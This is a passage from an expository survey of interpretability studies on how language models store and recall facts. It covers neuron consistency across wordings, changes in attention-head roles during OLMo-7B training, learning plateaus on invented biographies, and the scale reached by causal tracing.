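Suppose a fact has three wordings. The first depends on neurons A, B and C, the second on A, D and E, and the third on F, G and H. Only one of the eight neurons, A, appears more than once, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125. Chen and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.1, so even this fact would count as consistent.

Many facts failed this lenient test. For example, two wordings of the fact that Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor depended on largely different neurons. Chen and colleagues used three methods to find neurons, and the table gives the share of facts that all three classified as inconsistent. It also shows how well the effect of erasing the neurons found for one wording carried over to other wordings, with a higher score meaning that it carried over better.

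| Model | Inconsistent facts | Erasure score, consistent facts | Erasure score, inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 0.30 | 0.04 |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording barely affected the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording worked better but did much more damage. In Llama 3, this raised the score from 0.04 to 0.40 and raised perplexity on ordinary text by 105%.

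Chen and colleagues propose that a set of neurons often corresponds to one wording of a question about a fact, rather than to the fact itself, and that attention selects which set to use. As evidence, they found that weakening the strongest attention scores made the neurons for the current wording less active, while other neurons changed little.

The share of inconsistent facts rises from GPT-2 to Llama 3, which is surprising if better-known facts have more stable locations. Chen and colleagues speculate that the consistent facts may be the ones a model has mastered. But the models also differ in design, size and training data, so the increase may not be due to differences in knowledge. With a second cutoff, calculated separately for each model, the shares are 53%, 70% and 70%, but these can't be compared across models because the cutoff is about twice as high for Llama 2 as for Llama 3.

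Guessing could also make GPT-2 look more consistent. If the same neurons promote "French" for any question about a person's language, they will appear however the question about a French speaker is worded, even when the model has learned nothing about that person. In at least one of their analyses, Chen and colleagues used all 27,610 entries in their dataset, which probably include many facts that the models haven't learned. They could test this explanation by repeating the comparison with invented people.

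These results can be consistent with causal tracing. When the subject comes first, the MLP activations at its last token can't depend on the words that follow. Any difference between wordings must arise at later tokens, or in how later layers use the information from the subject. So a model could process the subject's name the same way each time and still depend on different neurons to answer.

### One model during training

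Comparing snapshots from one training run keeps the architecture fixed. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads. They used 40 snapshots, taken about every 20 billion training tokens up to 838 billion, and the final model, which was trained on about 2.7 trillion.

They wrote prompts for 160 facts in ten relations and removed those where the subject's name contained the answer. They call seven of the relations location-based, such as a country's capital or a landmark's city. The other three ask for a person's name, such as the director of a film. Accuracy reached 80% on the location-based relations at the fifth snapshot, after roughly 105 billion tokens, and on names at the fourteenth, after roughly 290 billion. For names, the correct answer was often among the model's top ten predictions before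 it was first, so the model still had to learn to rank it above other plausible people.

To find the components behind each prediction, Hakimi and colleagues worked backward from the output and kept only the connections that contributed more than a threshold. They then classified the attention heads by when they contributed. General heads contribute throughout the sentence. Relation-answer heads contribute mainly when the model produces answers for a particular relation, and fact-answer heads contribute only when it produces answers for particular facts.

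| Role | Heads at the start | Heads at the end |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The share of active heads rose from 11% to 41%, and the more specialized roles grew fastest. Heads often changed roles, mostly in early and late layers, while layers 10 to 18 were more stable. Many MLP layers moved from a general role to a relation-answer role around the seventh and eighth snapshots, when accuracy passed 80%. Those that specialized usually returned to a general role later.

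Components changed roles as OLMo-7B learned, but the results don't show that learning these facts caused the changes. The model was learning grammar, style and much else at the same time, and the number of active heads kept growing steadily after accuracy on location-based facts had reached 80%. Because the analysis covers every fact at every snapshot, the early results also include components that produced wrong answers. Some of the apparent change in how the model recalls facts may only reflect a rising share of correct answers.

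The fact-answer heads seem especially unstable. Hakimi and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.2 between the set in the last snapshot and the set in the final model (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one). If each set had 99 heads, they would share 33. But the model trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens between these two points, more than twice as many as all the earlier snapshots together cover, so the low overlap doesn't show that the heads were changing rapidly at any one time.

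The greater stability of the MLP layers may partly come from the method. Hakimi and colleagues treated each MLP layer, with its thousands of neurons, as a single component, so individual neurons could change their roles while the layer as a whole still contributed to everything. They also used a much higher threshold for MLP layers than for attention heads. They acknowledge that both choices could make MLP layers look more general than they are.

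Hakimi and colleagues considered causal tracing to require too much compute for 40 snapshots of a 7-billion-parameter model. Two snapshots would be enough to test the effect of knowledge more directly. A researcher could take facts that OLMo-7B gets wrong early in training and right later, and trace the same prompts at both points. Tracing facts that it gets right at both points would show how much the traces change for other reasons.

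### Learning facts about invented people

Training a small model on invented facts gives researchers more control, because they know exactly what data it learned from. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) created biographies of people with random names and six random attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The attributes can't be inferred from one another or from the person's name, so the model can answer reliably only by remembering them. The researchers tested it on each person using sentence patterns that had not appeared with that person in training, so it could not answer by repeating a memorized sentence.

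Their standard model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings. It learned in three phases:

1. It quickly learned which answers are common for each attribute, but nothing about individual people.
2. Its performance then stopped improving for a while. This plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about.
3. It began to learn which attributes belong to which person.

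During the plateau, the model guesses as well as it can without knowing facts about individual people. With 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, it would always name one of the 100 and be right 1% of the time. Zucchet and colleagues wanted to know what changes inside the model while its answers aren't improving.

They saved a model's attention patterns (the weights its heads put on earlier tokens) at different points in training. They then trained a new model from scratch, using one saved set of patterns throughout. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau and began learning about individuals right away. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the heads attended to the words that identify the attribute and not to the name. Attention to the name then increased during the plateau.

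These experiments suggest that the model learns where to look for information about a person before it learns most of the facts. Once attention connects the answer to the name, training can correct the layers that process the name. Before that, much of the correction goes to irrelevant tokens.

If larger models learn in a similar order, a model that knows few facts could still recall them the same way as one that knows many. Zucchet and colleagues also found that the plateau is shorter when some people appear much more often than others, as they do in real text. A model like GPT-2 XL could then learn the attention patterns needed for recall from famous subjects and still know little about anyone else. This is the best reason in these studies to expect that findings about the facts GPT-2 XL does recall also apply to stronger models, though it comes from a very small model trained on artificial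 text.

The same experiments show why active recall components don't prove that a model has learned a fact. As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to make overconfident predictions about people who weren't in its training data.

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, separated storing facts from using them even more strictly. They put facts into the MLP layer of a one-layer model by hand and trained only its attention to use them. Eight training examples were often enough for high accuracy. Because they chose where to put the facts, their model isn't evidence about where models store facts.

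### How far the tracing has gone

The largest model in any of these tracing studies is still GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, which Meng and colleagues traced in 2022. The largest models that Choe and colleagues tested have 14 billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues studied much stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but tested their answers and did not trace their internal states.

Recent work has extended the method to new kinds of facts and models more than to larger models. *PRISM Edit* (2026), which is unrelated to Saynova and colleagues' PRISM datasets, uses Llama 3 8B and 500 facts that change over time, such as who held an office in a given year. It adds noise separately to the subject and the date to follow the two kinds of information through the network. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adapts tracing to models that send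 each token through only some of their MLP components, called experts.

Both studies select facts by the model's output. *PRISM Edit* keeps only those that Llama answers correctly. The study of expert models compares the logits of the true object and a false one, and requires a large enough difference between the clean and noisy runs. Selecting facts this way makes effects easier to measure, but it leaves out facts about which a model is uncertain, and the set of facts may differ between models.

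Researchers also still use GPT-2. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) studies models from DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL, along with newer models of similar size. It considers individual attention heads and MLP neurons, and by its count GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and 76,800 neurons. The number of possible combinations of heads and neurons grows very quickly with model size, so researchers have a practical reason to keep using small models even though much more knowledgeable ones are available.
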